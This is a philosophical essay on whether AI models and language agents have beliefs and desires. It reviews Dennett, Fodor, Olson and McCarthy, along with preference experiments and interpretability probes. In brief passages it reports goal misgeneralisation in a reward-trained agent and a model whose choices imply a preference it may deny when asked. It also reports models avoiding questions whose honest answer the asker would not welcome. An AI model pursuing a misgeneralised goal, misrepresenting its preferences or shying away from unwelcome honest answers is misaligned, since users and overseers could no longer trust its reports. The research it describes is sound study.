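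One suggestion was that a belief is a pattern of activity in the network's hidden units. When the network receives "Dogs have fur", their activity takes the values 21, 75, 73 and 12, and other sentences produce other patterns. Ramsey and colleagues reply that you have believed for years that kangaroos are marsupials, mostly without thinking about it, whereas the network has only one pattern at a time and loses it when the next sentence arrives. Their critics then proposed that the belief is the network's lasting disposition to produce the pattern, as a sugar lump is soluble even when it is dry. This accounts for beliefs that you hold while not thinking about them. But the same weights underlie all the dispositions, so Ramsey and colleagues still see no sense in saying that one of them was at work and another idle.

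They may be asking for more separateness than Henry's case requires. We know that Henry will now look in the wrong place for his keys and that his other beliefs are unchanged. Training could presumably produce a network that answers "false" to "Dogs have fur" and gives the old answers to the other fifteen sentences. Many weights would have changed, but the network would have lost one piece of information and kept the rest. Pieces of information are separate in this sense to the degree that one can change while the others stay the same. We have to find out by experiment whether a large network has this kind of separateness, as researchers now try to do with language models.

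### How much inner organisation belief requires

The look-up machine has a separate, unrelated entry for every occasion, whereas in Network A the same few weights contribute to every answer. Network A can respond correctly to "Cats have legs" although nobody supplied that answer. It is far from believing anything, because all it can do is sort sentences, but unlike the machine, it can apply what it learned from some cases to others.

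This suggests that when an agent believes something, the same stored information should help to produce its different responses on that subject, and changing that information should affect them together. This constraint on inner organisation is close to what Evans wanted of a speaker who uses one state for each word instead of one for each sentence. It excludes the tapes and, if its instructions are an unconnected list, the computer in Peacocke's Body. It doesn't specify where the information is, what it is made of, or whether each piece is stored in its own place.

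The radio example supports another constraint, that the processing must belong to the agent and not to another thinker whose answers the agent passes on. Block describes Jones, who plays two grandmasters at once and copies each one's moves against the other. Because the moves are the grandmasters', Jones's brilliant games are not evidence that he is brilliant.

It also seems reasonable to require that an agent can gain or lose one belief without gaining or losing all the others. But the examples do not show that each belief must be a separate sentence or part, or that everything with beliefs must process information as we do. Block imagines meeting Martians who write for our journals and whose films we enjoy, and then learning that their minds work on quite different principles. He says it would be chauvinism to decide that they had never been intelligent. He infers from the tapes only that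 *some* kinds of processing rule out intelligence, and admits that he can't say exactly what the necessary "richness" is.

Functionalists can accept all of these constraints, since each concerns what inner states do. Fodor can accept them too, but he would also require inner sentences, and he needs other arguments for that requirement. McDowell could treat them as conditions that enable an animal to think. Dispositionalists and Dennett can accept them only if they do not claim that patterns in outward behaviour are always enough. Dennett in effect avoided that claim when he ruled out explosive searches.

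Child would have to give up the claim that producing interpretable behaviour is the only constraint on inner processing. He could still claim that inner states need not match a person's beliefs one by one, because a network whose connections are shared between beliefs can meet the constraints as well as a set of separate sentences can. Alternatively, he could keep his original claim and say that the look-up robot has beliefs. This position is consistent, and no experiment could refute it, but he would have to accept that the robot believes the shop shuts at six even though nothing inside it connects its answer about the shop at half past six with its answer at seven.

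## Which artificial system would be the agent, and whether it would want anything

A household robot has a body, so when we ask whether it wants bread, we know what "it" is. A language agent searching for the cheapest train to Leeds is harder to pick out. Part of it may run on the user's laptop and part in a data centre, where the same model may be answering thousands of other people.

de Pinedo-Garcia and Noble, who extend the personal/subpersonal distinction to artificial agents, draw it between an agent's dealings with its environment and the physical or computational conditions that make those dealings possible. They criticise some researchers in artificial life, who build computer models of living things, for claiming to do without this distinction while describing their creations as agents from beginning to end.

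The distinction is easy to apply to a cat because the boundary between the cat and its surroundings is clear. But we have to decide what the train-finding agent includes. Suppose it writes "first site out of date" in a file and reads the file an hour later. If the agent is just the model, it has consulted something in its environment, as Maya does when she reads a shopping list. If the file is part of the agent, the agent has done something more like remembering, and reading the file is one of the processes that let it do so.

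### Four candidates

At least four things could be the "whole" in a case like this:

| Candidate | How long it lasts | What holds it together | What it controls |
|---|---|---|---|
| The trained weights | Until someone deletes the last copy | One set of numbers, which serves many unrelated conversations at once | Nothing, until a computer calculates with them |
| One running conversation | Until the exchange ends | The text so far, which can affect every later token | The next piece of text |
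| The character portrayed | As long as some model goes on portraying it | A name, a manner and a history, which later text may contradict | Nothing, except through the model that portrays it |
| The language agent | As long as its files and software stay in use | Notes and plans that connect one step with the next | Searches, purchases and whatever else its tools allow |

The weights last longest, but they cannot hold the belief that the first site is out of date, because they do not change when the agent learns this. At most, they could have standing beliefs, such as that Leeds is in England. It is also unclear how to count them. In *Towards a Theory of AI Personhood*, Ward (2025) asks whether each copy of a model's weights would be a separate person or all the copies would be the same person, and what we should say if one copy were then trained a little more. He doubts that these questions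 have clear answers.

A conversation gains information as it goes on. But if the user opens a second conversation to ask about hotels, it may have none of the information from the first.

Developers often give a model a character to play. Suppose a travel company has its model answer as Tess, who loves trains and hates flying. The same model could write a dialogue between Tess and an airline pilot, and the two characters would want different things without any conflict in the model.

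The language agent can pursue one task for days, change its plan when a site goes down, and spend money. It is less unified than an animal, since its developers could replace the model and leave the notes and the task in place. But of the four candidates, it is the best one for something that could keep wanting a cheap ticket and act on that desire.

### Which being would do the thinking

In *The Metaphysics of Artificial Intelligence*, Olson (2019) complains that philosophers ask whether computers could think but hardly ever ask which thing would do the thinking. He argues that any thought in a computer would need a thinker. If thoughts could occur in a computer without one, they could also occur in a human being without one, and his own thoughts would give him no reason to believe that he exists. He considers several candidates for the thinker.

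The obvious answer is that the hardware thinks. Olson considers this the best answer because he believes that we are organisms and that a computer is the nearest equivalent. But it has some odd results. A machine that ran a thinking program for an hour would be a thinker for that hour and have no intelligence the rest of the time. Erasing its data would not destroy anyone, and sending the data to another machine would not move anyone. Large language models add another difficulty, because the same chips may work on many people's conversations within a second. The hardware would then have a jumble of unrelated thoughts, including Tess's and the pilot's.

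Perhaps the thinker is made of the same matter as the computer without being the computer, as some philosophers say a statue is distinct from its lump of clay. The thinker could then come into existence when the program starts and move when the data move. Olson objects that the computer and the thinker would be physically identical and have the same surroundings, yet only one of them would think. This conflicts with the principle that physically identical *things* with the same surroundings and history must be mentally alike, but not with Child's claim about supervenience, which is about whole worlds, because a world physically like ours would contain both the computer and the thinker.

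Olson rejects the idea that the program thinks. A program, in the sense of a sequence of instructions, can exist before anyone runs it. If it ran on two machines at once, one thinker might be happy and the other unhappy, although both would be the same program. This objection also applies to the trained weights if by "weights" we mean the pattern that all the copies share.

If the thinker were instead the series of electronic events that occur when the program runs, it would be something like the running conversation. Olson replies that those events would *be* the thinking, and that saying thoughts think is like saying "dances dance". Another proposal is that the thinker is a stage of the computer's history, from when the program starts until it stops. But on that theory the computer also thinks while its stage does. If both wondered what would happen to them in a data transfer, the right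 answers might differ.

If a thinker is made of matter, we also need to say which parts belong to it. A computer's keyboard seems not to, so we might include only the parts directly involved in thinking. But seeing a face and remembering a name involve different parts of a brain, and probably different circuits in a machine. If each activity belonged to a thing made up of exactly the parts involved in it, nothing could both see a face and remember whose it was.

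Christian List takes a simpler view in *Can AI systems have free will?* (2025). He says that if a computer runs a program that makes choices, the agent is the AI system as a whole, just as a person, rather than her brain, makes choices. Olson objects that the word "system" can refer to almost anything. His objection is fair, but we manage with similar vagueness elsewhere. We can count universities, and say when one has closed, without deciding whether its boiler is part of it. Olson concludes only that nobody has yet given a satisfactory account of artificial thinkers, not that there could be none.

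### Three accounts of desire

Philosophers disagree about what wanting is. The disagreement rarely matters for people, who usually satisfy every account, but a machine might satisfy only some of them.

On the most popular account, to want something is to be disposed to bring it about. Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini (2025), in *AI Wellbeing*, quote Robert Stalnaker's version, in which someone who wants something tends to do what would bring it about if her beliefs were true. Maya wants bread, for instance, because she tends to do what would get her bread if she were right about the shops. Stalnaker also defines belief by its tendency to help satisfy desires, so we have to look for beliefs and desires together.

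This account may count too much as desire. Warren Quinn imagined a man who is disposed to turn on every radio he sees, though not because he wants to hear anything. Many people would say he does not really want the radios to be on. On a second account, to want something is to be in a state that marks it as good in some way, so the man lacks a desire because nothing about a playing radio strikes him as good. A smoker who wants a cigarette but is sure it would do him no good seems to be a counterexample. Defenders can say that the cigarette still *seems* good to him, much as a straight stick in water still looks bent to someone who knows it is straight.

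A third account ties desire to pleasure or reward. On the hedonic version, wanting something means being disposed to feel pleasure when it seems to have happened. Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini object that someone could act purely from duty, without pleasure. If machines feel nothing, this version implies that they want nothing. Timothy Schroeder's version requires no feeling. Roughly, a creature wants something if getting it counts as a reward, meaning that it drives a certain kind of learning. A language model with fixed weights does not learn this way while people use it. An agent that notes "second site was cheaper, start there next time" does learn something, but it is unclear whether this is the right kind of learning.

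Whichever account we prefer, an agent's desire is different from several things that people easily mistake for it. In the case of the train-finding agent, we can distinguish:

- **the designer's aim:** the company wants customers to come back;
- **the training reward:** during training, the developers' software gave the agent a point each time it found the cheapest ticket on a practice site;
- **the written instruction:** the user typed "Find me the cheapest train to Leeds";
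- **what the agent is disposed to bring about:** on the practice sites, the cheapest ticket was always at the top of the page, so the agent may have learned to go for whichever ticket is at the top.

Nobody would notice the difference until the agent encountered a site that listed tickets by departure time. Ward explains that a system trained by reward need not adopt the reward as its goal. Researchers call it "goal misgeneralisation" when a system competently pursues the wrong goal in a new setting even though its developers specified the right one in training. A child whose parents give her sweets for practising the piano may likewise come to want the sweets, the praise or the music.

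### McCarthy's thermostat

John McCarthy's thermostat is probably the simplest machine that anyone has seriously credited with a goal. *Ascribing Mental Qualities to Machines* (McCarthy 1979) describes a thermostat that turns the heat on when the room is a degree too cold, turns it off when the room is a degree too hot, and otherwise does nothing. McCarthy ascribes to it three possible beliefs, "The room is too cold", "The room is too hot" and "The room is OK", and one goal, that the room should be OK. He admits that nobody needs these ascriptions to understand a thermostat and that he makes them partly to provoke, but he thinks they are legitimate and notes that they fit thermostats with quite different mechanisms.

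McCarthy also describes a fault in his own heating. It was too hot upstairs, and he wondered whether one of the thermostats "believed" something false, but a valve had stuck, so the controller could not turn off the hot water. The family turned off the whole system until the house cooled down, and then let both floors warm up together. The system could physically have done this too, but McCarthy says it lacked "the knowledge or the will".

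On the dispositional account, the thermostat just about wants the room to be OK, since it does what would make the room OK if its readings were accurate. But it has only one way of doing this, and it had none once the valve stuck. If a desire has to lead an agent to new means when the old ones fail, the thermostat has no desire.

The thermostat does worse on the other accounts of desire. McCarthy suggests that we treat a machine's goals as beliefs of the form "It would be good if …". But the thermostat only compares the temperature with a setting. A frost alarm makes the same kind of comparison, and we have no reason to say that the alarm represents warmth as good. The thermostat also feels no pleasure and learns nothing when the room warms up. We can explain why it keeps the room at 20 degrees by what the people who live there want, and if they turn the dial to 18, its "goal" changes at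 once.

### Agents with their goals on file

Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini argue that language agents do much better than this. They ultimately aim to show that such agents may have wellbeing, but their argument about belief and desire does not depend on that conclusion. Their main example comes from a 2023 experiment by Joon Sung Park and colleagues, who put language agents in a simulated town called Smallville. The software kept a written record of what each agent observed. The underlying model scored these memories for importance, drew general conclusions from them, and wrote a plan for each day. One agent's initial description included the goal of planning a Valentine's Day party. It invited everyone in town, asked what they would like to do, and used their answers in its plans.

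The case that the agent has beliefs and desires looks strong on the dispositional account and on Davidson's and Dennett's versions of interpretationism. The agent behaved in ways that tended to bring about a party, and its many conversations would make little sense if we ignored that goal. The agent also avoids the main fault of Block's look-up machine, since one stored goal helped produce many different actions. Philosophers who think that belief partly consists in dispositions to conscious experience will not accept this argument if the agent is not conscious. Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini reply that even Eric Schwitzgebel, who holds this view, would have to count the agent as a borderline believer.

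They then argue that the agent meets Fodor's conditions as well:

1. A system has beliefs and desires if it has states that have contents, help to cause what it does, and largely obey our everyday generalisations about belief and desire.
2. The sentences in the agent's files have contents.
3. Those sentences help to cause what the agent does.
4. The agent largely behaves as the everyday generalisations predict.
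5. So the agent has beliefs and desires.

Some functionalists would reject the first step. They think the science of *human* cognition defines the role of belief, and a language agent is built very differently from a human. Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini mention the usual answer that this requirement is chauvinistic. Block's Martians, whose minds work on quite different principles from ours, make that answer persuasive.

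The second step is true in one sense, since "I am planning a party" means something in English. But Searle would say it means something only to us, like the marks on the multiplying clerks' slips. The agent does more with the sentence than the clerks do with their marks, because it goes on to invite people. Whether that makes the sentence mean something to the agent depends partly on whether talking to simulated neighbours is the right kind of contact with a world.

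A sentence can cause behaviour without being a desire, which is a problem for the third step. Suppose an actor picks a card that reads "You want to give a party" and improvises for an hour. The card explains what he does, but he may hate parties. The files also contain only part of what guides the agent. Nobody has to write down that guests need to know the date, because the model supplies this. Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini say that the agents' language of thought is English, which can be true of the files even if the model's processing contains no sentences.

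An opponent can accept the fourth step and explain it differently. The model learned from an enormous amount of human writing, so it can continue a story about someone who wants to give a party. Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini discuss a novelist who works out at each stage what her characters would do, given what they believe and want. To avoid crediting the characters with minds, they propose that a thing has no beliefs or desires if the explanation of each of its actions depends on someone else's thoughts about that action. This also excludes marionettes and, they think, companies such as Microsoft.

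On this proposal, Tess is the model's marionette if the model has beliefs about what Tess would say. The party-planning agent is not a marionette, because the model is one of its parts, whereas a puppeteer is not part of the puppet. But the proposal's condition seems too strict. A soldier who did everything on an officer's detailed orders would still have beliefs and desires, even though the officer had thought of each action first.

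Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini are more doubtful that a language model on its own is an agent, because its desires may not be stable enough. Such stability also matters in List's account of agency.

### List's test for an intentional agent

List defines an intentional agent as something that can act toward goals on the basis of states such as beliefs and desires. Beliefs represent what things are like, and desires represent a state to be achieved or rank several such states. He thinks an agent has free will if it also has alternatives to choose from and if its beliefs, desires and intentions control what it does. He does not try to settle whether any existing system meets these criteria.

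These definitions are so broad that the position of a thermostat's dial might count as a desire. List excludes the thermostat by applying them only to things we have good *explanatory* reasons to treat as agents. We can explain everything a thermostat does by describing its switch, but we may learn nothing about why a language agent tried a second site from the details of its calculations. Dennett sometimes holds that the explanatory success of treating something as an agent *makes* it an agent. List takes that success as evidence of agency, just as a driving licence is evidence of the ability to drive but not the ability itself.

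Ward's condition of control is more demanding. An agent's desire controls an action if the agent would not have performed the action without the desire, and with the desire would also have performed it in other, similar circumstances. McCarthy proposed something like the first half in 1979, when he suggested that a machine's output is a deliberate action if it would have been different had the machine's intentions been different. The second half rules out many accidental effects of wording. If an agent picks the cheap ticket when the user writes "cheapest" but not when the user writes "lowest fare", a desire for a low price does not control its choice. Ward warns that language models sometimes respond to irrelevant features of a prompt.

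### Asking models what they prefer

Since 2025, researchers have tested whether models' choices are stable enough to count as preferences. Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Utility Engineering*, wrote 500 short descriptions of possible outcomes, such as "You receive a pet parrot", and showed them in pairs to 23 models. Each model had to choose the outcome it preferred by answering "A" or "B". The researchers repeated the questions and swapped the order of the options to get a probability for each pair.

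They then checked for cycles. Someone who prefers a parrot to a kayak, a kayak to a bicycle, and a bicycle to a parrot has no consistent ranking. If a model chose at random between each pair, about a quarter of all sets of three outcomes would form a cycle. In the largest models, fewer than 1% did.

Mazeika and colleagues also tried to summarise each model's choices with a utility function, which gives every outcome a number for how strongly the model favours it. To allow for some inconsistency, they treated each outcome's utility as varying around a mean μ with a variance σ². The probability of choosing *x* over *y* is then

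P(*x* over *y*) = Φ((μ<sub>x</sub> − μ<sub>y</sub>) / √(σ<sub>x</sub>² + σ<sub>y</sub>²)),

where Φ turns the result into a probability using the normal curve. If the parrot has a mean of 1, the kayak has a mean of 0 and each has a variance of 0.5, the model should choose the parrot about 84% of the time. These functions predicted the choices of larger models better than those of smaller ones. The researchers could also estimate the utilities from the models' internal activations, so the ranking shows up in the processing as well as in the answers.

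Some of the rankings were disturbing. GPT-4o's choices implied that it would trade about ten American lives for one Japanese life, though it may deny this preference if asked directly. It is hard to say whether the choices or the denial would show what the model wants, or whether either would.

The researchers also asked open questions, such as which painting a model would save from a museum fire, to see whether the utilities guided anything beyond the forced choices. The largest models named the option with the highest utility more than 60% of the time. But the models were still only answering questions about hypothetical situations.

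Other researchers have tried to compare what models say they prefer with what they do. Gu, Wang and Han (2025), in *Alignment Revisited*, compared the principles models state in general terms with their decisions in detailed scenarios, but the scenarios were still imaginary, such as deciding where to send a runaway trolley. *Do Language Models Think Consistently?* (2025) describes a test of whether models change their choices in everyday dilemmas after the prompt names the values behind each option. Larger models generally changed their choices less often.

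Yamin, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *Can Revealed Preferences Clarify LLM Alignment and Steering?*, had models choose between actions with uncertain results and inferred their preferences from those choices. These inferred preferences described the models' later actions substantially better than the models' stated preferences did. A questionnaire like the one with the parrot may therefore be a poor guide to what a model will do.

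### Making models carry out their choices

In *AI Revealed Preferences*, Wang, Lobanova and colleagues (2026) criticised earlier studies because the models in them faced no consequences. In their own experiments, twenty models from ten providers had to choose a task and then do it.

In one experiment, each model chose between a shorter and a longer version of the same task, such as sorting 20 words into alphabetical order or sorting 40. Each model made 900 choices across three kinds of tedious task and three kinds of creative task, such as inventing metaphors. Most models chose the shorter version more often for tedious tasks than for creative ones, even when the researchers compared tasks that required the same amount of output, which suggests that the models were not just avoiding length. The difference was generally larger in more capable models, though the trend was too weak to rule out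 chance among models that answered without a separate reasoning stage.

In another experiment, models chose which of two questions to answer. Of the 200 questions, 180 came from Quora. The researchers wrote the other 20 to elicit the kind of text that models produce when free to write anything, which is usually contemplative. Nearly every model chose these "leisure" questions most often and avoided questions that asked for product recommendations or ethical judgements. The gap between the most and least popular categories was typically large enough that a model would choose a question from the more popular one 97% of the time. In a further analysis, models tended to avoid questions whose honest answer the person asking would not welcome.

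More capable models had fewer cycles in their choices between questions. But some models strongly favoured whichever option came first, or whichever came second. When Wang and colleagues left out the models with the strongest position bias, the trend for questions weakened, and a third experiment, with tasks from various occupations, no longer showed a clear trend. They prefer the results for all twenty models because, they argue, a model that chooses by position is inconsistent whatever the cause. That is reasonable for measuring consistency, but to know whether a model has a desire that is merely unstable, we also need to know whether it was responding to the tasks at all.

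Making models do what they choose is an improvement, but it shows less than it would with people. Someone who chooses to sort 40 words has to put up with the boredom. A model writes its choice on the first line and then carries it out, which may just be another case of following an instruction. Wang and colleagues use "preference" only for a disposition to choose, and take no position on whether models experience anything. Their results are some evidence that models want certain things on the dispositional account of desire, but much weaker evidence on the hedonic account, which requires pleasure.

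We could learn more by testing whether a model will do something else to get what it prefers, as Maya will walk to a second shop for bread. Wang and colleagues report that Zhou and Ackerman tried in 2026 to use models' preferences to improve their performance on tasks, and found no reliable effect. The models may already have been doing their best, or may have had no reason to expect the reward, so this does not prove that their preferences don't motivate them. But if a preference never leads a model to do anything else to satisfy it, that preference is very different from Maya's desire for bread.

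It is also unclear whose preferences these experiments measure. A probability of choosing the parrot is calculated from many separate conversations, none of which carries over to the next. If the agent is the trained model, this is like asking one person the same question many times. If each conversation is a separate agent, it is more like an opinion poll, and a lack of cycles mostly shows how alike the agents are. *Would a Large Language Model Pay Extra for a View?* (2026) also cites studies in which giving a model a persona substantially changed the preferences it expressed, so some of the measured preferences may belong to the model's usual character rather than to its weights.

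None of these experiments followed one language agent, with its own notes and tools, through a long task. To test whether such an agent wants a cheap ticket, researchers could block the site it is using, change the wording of its instructions or offer it a faster train at a higher price. They could then see whether it looks for another way to get the low fare, and what it will give up for it.

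## Whether language models have beliefs

An agent that wants a cheap ticket to Leeds can do little to get one without beliefs, such as the belief that one timetable site has lower fares than another. Researchers look for beliefs in language models by asking a model whether something is true, checking whether its choices fit its answers, and examining its activations for a representation of what it has said.

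How much each kind of evidence matters depends on what belief is. A model's answers are most relevant to views that tie belief to what a believer can report. Interpretationists and dispositionalists will be more interested in whether the model's answers fit its choices, while Fodor and many functionalists also need to know about its internal processes.

### Answers and probabilities

The easiest way to test whether a model has beliefs is to ask it questions and check that its answers are coherent. If it says that whales are mammals and that all mammals have lungs, it should also say that whales have lungs. *Evaluating Language Model Character Traits* (2024) describes a test of this kind on models from the Claude and Mistral families. Larger models tended to be somewhat more coherent, although Claude 1.2, an early model, did best. The paper acknowledges that these results are evidence of belief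 only if one accepts question-answering as a measure of belief. A model trained on human writing might give coherent answers simply because well-informed writers do.

*Are language models rational?* (2024) objects to treating a high probability calculated by the model as a strong belief, because the model assigns probabilities to possible next words rather than to propositions. After the words "The capital of France is", a model may divide its probability between "Paris", "the" and "located". If "Paris" gets only 60%, that doesn't mean the model doubts that Paris is the capital.

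### Predicting choices from a single number

Smolin and Wilder (2026), in *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models*, avoided both problems by treating a model's degree of belief as a hidden number that each of its answers reflects imperfectly. They tested nine models, from the small Gemma 3 4B to GPT-5.6 Terra, on 500 cases in each of three domains:

- patients from a US health survey, who might or might not have chronic kidney disease;
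- games of Werewolf, in which players try to work out who among them is secretly a werewolf;
- social science experiments, where the model had to predict which of two conditions produced the higher average result.

Each model answered sixteen questions about every case. Three asked how likely something was, for example that a 70-year-old man without diabetes had kidney disease. The model answered one with a number, one on a scale from "very unlikely" to "very likely", and one with a range of percentages. Another question asked for a decision, such as whether to screen the man. The other twelve gave four decision rules, each worded three ways. One rule, for example, was to screen him if the probability of disease was at least 20%. Its second wording offered a bet that gained four points if he had the disease and lost one if he did not. In the third, missing a case was four times as bad as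 screening a healthy patient. The three wordings are equivalent for anyone who wants the best average result, since if *p* is the probability of disease, the bet is worth taking when 4*p* is greater than 1 − *p*, which is when *p* is above 20%.

Smolin and Wilder assumed that a model's choices depend on its hidden degree of belief *z* in a simple way. If *q* is the probability that the model chooses to act, then

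ln(*q* / (1 − *q*)) = α + β ln(*z* / (1 − *z*)).

They estimated α and β separately for each decision. β is always positive and measures how sharply the choice depends on *z*. Together, α and β determine the value of *z* at which the model acts half the time. If that value is 20% and β is 3, a model with a 30% degree of belief will recommend screening about 83% of the time, and one with a 10% degree of belief about 8% of the time.

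The researchers fitted this formula to some of the cases, then tested it on new ones. They inferred *z* from the three answers about likelihood and used it to predict the thirteen decisions, and then did the reverse. If a model's answers to different questions were unrelated, no single number could predict them.

They scored the predictions in two ways. The concordance index is the share of pairs of cases that the predictions put in the right order, so guessing gives about 0.5 and perfect prediction gives 1. *R*² is the share of the variation in the answers that the predictions account for. Highly capable models had concordance indices between 0.8 and 0.95 and *R*² values between 60% and 90%. Less capable models scored much lower. Adding a second hidden number did not noticeably improve the predictions.

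The most capable models also remained predictable when the researchers fitted the formula to two domains and tested it on the third, or did the same with the three wordings. *R*² for these models was roughly 0.6 to 0.8, while predictions for weaker models became much worse. For the best models, the probability they stated when asked directly had over 90% of the predictive power of all their other answers combined.

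Smolin and Wilder conclude that highly capable models are worth describing as believers, but that early models may not be. Their comparison is of capability rather than age, since Gemma 3 4B is weak largely because it is small. They found that even the weaker models were more likely to act when *z* was higher, though their thresholds changed with the wording. These models often needed a higher probability to accept a bet than to make the equivalent decision in another form. People are sensitive to wording too, so this does not show that the weaker models had no beliefs.

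In a further experiment, Gemma 3 12B and DeepSeek V3.2 wrote five separate pieces of reasoning about each of 30 cases and gave five probabilities after each piece. About half the variation in the probabilities for a case came from which piece of reasoning the model had just written. So a degree of belief may belong partly to one conversation and not only to the trained weights.

### What a sceptic can accept

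Smolin and Wilder say that a sceptic could accept all their results and still deny that models believe anything, because they tested only how well an assumed belief predicts what a model does. A short program that calculates a patient's risk from his age and blood pressure and compares it with whatever threshold we enter would also do well on the kidney questions, but few people would say that the program believes he is ill.

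An interpretationist will instead conclude that the capable models do have degrees of belief about the patients. The models meet a definition that Smolin and Wilder quote from Goldstein and Lederman (2025), which, like Dennett's, makes successful prediction the test of belief. The interpretationist can add that the risk program handles only one kind of decision, while a model can also explain the result to the patient and suggest another test. But Smolin and Wilder limited the experiment to single decisions about yes-or-no questions, so it did not examine whether the same degree of belief would guide those other actions. They leave longer tasks to future work.

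Someone who thinks that belief requires a certain kind of inner state has to look at how models produce their answers.

### Training a probe and testing what it finds

A probe is a small program that researchers train to detect something in a model's activations. Suppose we want a probe that tells whether a model has represented a sentence as true. Real models have thousands of activations at each layer, but we can imagine one with only two:

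1. We write some true sentences, such as "Leeds is in England", and some false ones, such as "Leeds is in Spain".
2. We run the model on each sentence and record the activations at one layer after the last word. Suppose that two true sentences give (3, 1) and (4, 2), and two false ones give (1, 3) and (2, 4).
3. We look for a way of weighting and adding the activations that gives positive scores for true sentences and negative scores for false ones. Subtracting the second number from the first works here, since the scores are 2, 2, −2 and −2.
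4. We try the same calculation on new sentences, preferably about other subjects.
5. We run the model on "Leeds is in England" again, but change (3, 1) to (1, 3) partway through and let it carry on.

If the probe passes the fourth step, the activations carry information about which sentences are true. Only the fifth step tests whether the model uses that information. If the model then tells an English traveller that she will need a passport for Leeds, the change has affected more than one stock answer. If its behaviour does not change, the probe may have found information that does not affect what the model does.

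Chalmers's *Propositional Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence* (2025) gives a good example of both tests. Kenneth Li and colleagues trained a network on the board game Othello and reported in 2023 that they could use probes on its activations to determine which squares held black tiles and which held white. They then altered the activations so that a black tile registered as white. The network's next moves suited the altered board better than the actual one.

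Probes can fail to generalise because they have learned to detect something other than truth. If most of the true sentences in our first step mentioned England, the probe might only be detecting mentions of England. It might instead be detecting what people generally say, in which case it would classify common misconceptions as true. Testing it on new subjects would expose the first mistake, but exposing the second would require sentences that most people get wrong.

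Attempts to change what a model has stored have also had mixed results. Chalmers describes how, in 2022, Meng and colleagues located "The Eiffel Tower is in Paris" in a language model. They scrambled the activations for "The Eiffel Tower" so that the model no longer answered "Paris", then restored the original activations a few at a time to see which brought the answer back. After finding an important layer this way, they adjusted its weights so that the model answered "Rome". The edited model even advised people who wanted to see the tower to fly to Rome. But later researchers found that an edited model did not continue the prompt "Rome has a tower called" with "the Eiffel Tower".

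The experiment suggests that one piece of information can be separate enough to change without retraining the whole network, which bears on Ramsey, Stich and Garon's argument about networks that store everything together. But a person who came to believe that the tower was in Rome could answer both when asked where the tower is and when asked which tower is in Rome, so the edit seems to have changed responses to certain prompts more than it changed a belief.

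### Chalmers on propositional interpretability

Many researchers who study the insides of models look for concepts, such as a pattern of activation that occurs when a text is about bridges. Chalmers argues that finding concepts is not enough to understand what a system is doing, because the concepts of killing and of humans are both active whether the system represents "Kill humans" or "Don't kill humans". Identifying a whole proposition is not enough either, since the system might aim to make it true, believe it, or merely suppose it. He uses the term "propositional interpretability" for explaining a system by its attitudes to propositions.

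Chalmers's long-term goal is "thought logging", or keeping a running record of a system's attitudes. In his example, a log for a chess program would record that the program aims to win and judges with a confidence of 0.8 that moving its queen to a certain square will win. It would then record the new aim of making that move, followed by the move itself. Ideally, the log would also show which attitudes led to which others. He expects this work to take decades.

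Existing methods for identifying a language model's beliefs are still very limited. A standard probe tests for one proposition chosen beforehand, so it cannot discover an unexpected one. Feng and colleagues made some progress in 2024 by training separate probes for names and for countries, and another to detect which name goes with which country. Together, the probes could recover facts such as "Greg lives in Italy" from a model's activations. The method was still restricted to the few kinds of fact that the researchers had prepared for.

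Chalmers also discusses what would make an activation represent one thing rather than another. Some philosophers say it depends on *information*, meaning what the activation regularly occurs with, and others say it depends on *use*, meaning what the activation leads the system to do. Probes mainly test for information, and interventions mainly test for use. Many theories now combine the two, but nobody has a complete theory of what gives mental states their contents. *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs* (2024) says that research on reading beliefs from activations lacks a shared theoretical basis and understanding of its goal.

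Even a representation that passes both tests may not be a belief of the whole system, as the information in Maya's visual system shows. Language models present a further difficulty because much of what they read is not asserted by anyone. If a story says that the key is in the chest, a model must keep track of the key's location to continue the story well. A probe might give the same result for a story, a witness's lie and a report that the model will rely on when directing a robot. To find a belief, we would have to show that the information guides the system when its task depends on what is actually true.

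Chalmers's programme allows for "generalised" attitudes, so it does not require ordinary beliefs. Even a thermostat might have generalised attitudes, and they need not involve a mind. Chalmers could therefore log everything a model represents and aims at without settling whether it believes anything in the sense that Maya does.

### Information that a model can report

Researchers at Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, looked inside language models for a division much like Stich's division between beliefs and subdoxastic states. *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (Gurnee and colleagues, 2026) starts from global workspace theory, according to which information in the brain becomes consciously accessible when many specialised processes can use it at once, while most of the brain's work goes on separately.

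They began by finding activations that dispose a model to say a particular word at some later point. A small change in the activations *h* at layer ℓ affects the final layer, both at the same place in the text and at later places. Gurnee and colleagues averaged this effect over many places in a thousand texts:

J<sub>ℓ</sub> = average of ∂*h*<sub>final, *t*′</sub> / ∂*h*<sub>ℓ, *t*</sub>, where *t*′ is the same place as *t* or a later one.

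From this average they calculated a direction for each token, such that moving the activations in that direction makes the model more likely to output that token. They averaged because they wanted to find the words a model is generally ready to output, rather than a word that happens to follow in one text. "J-space" is their name for the activations that can be made by combining a few of these directions. It typically holds about 25 of the directions at once and accounts for no more than a tenth of the variation in the model's activations.

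Most of the experiments were on Claude Sonnet 4.5. In one, the model read a passage in Spanish that never mentioned which language it was in. The researchers then replaced the "Spanish" component of the activations with an equal amount of "French" while the model processed a question about the passage:

| Task | Original result | Result after the swap |
|---|---|---|
| Name the language of the passage | Spanish | French |
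| Name a famous author who wrote in it | Gabriel García Márquez | Victor Hugo |
| Give its word for "hello" | Hola | Bonjour |
| Continue the passage | Fluent Spanish | Fluent Spanish |
| Say whether a passage with a French sentence inserted changes language | Yes | Yes |

Results were similar across eight passages. The model evidently had information about the language in some other form, which the swap did not change, and used it to write Spanish and detect French.

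Another experiment used text with lines of roughly equal length. When the model continued the text, it broke its lines at about the right place, but no numbers appeared in the J-space. When the researchers asked how long a line was, numbers did appear, and the model answered 46. Replacing numbers in the forties with numbers in the sixties changed this answer to 65 but did not affect where the model broke its lines.

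The information that guides the line breaks is a good candidate for a subdoxastic state, since it guides them without going through the states the model uses for reports and reasoning. The model differs from Tom in one respect, because asking it about line length brings a number into the J-space, while Tom cannot bring his rule about adjectives to mind even when asked. Perhaps the isolated information produces a second, accessible state, much as information about the images in Maya's eyes produces her belief about the tree.

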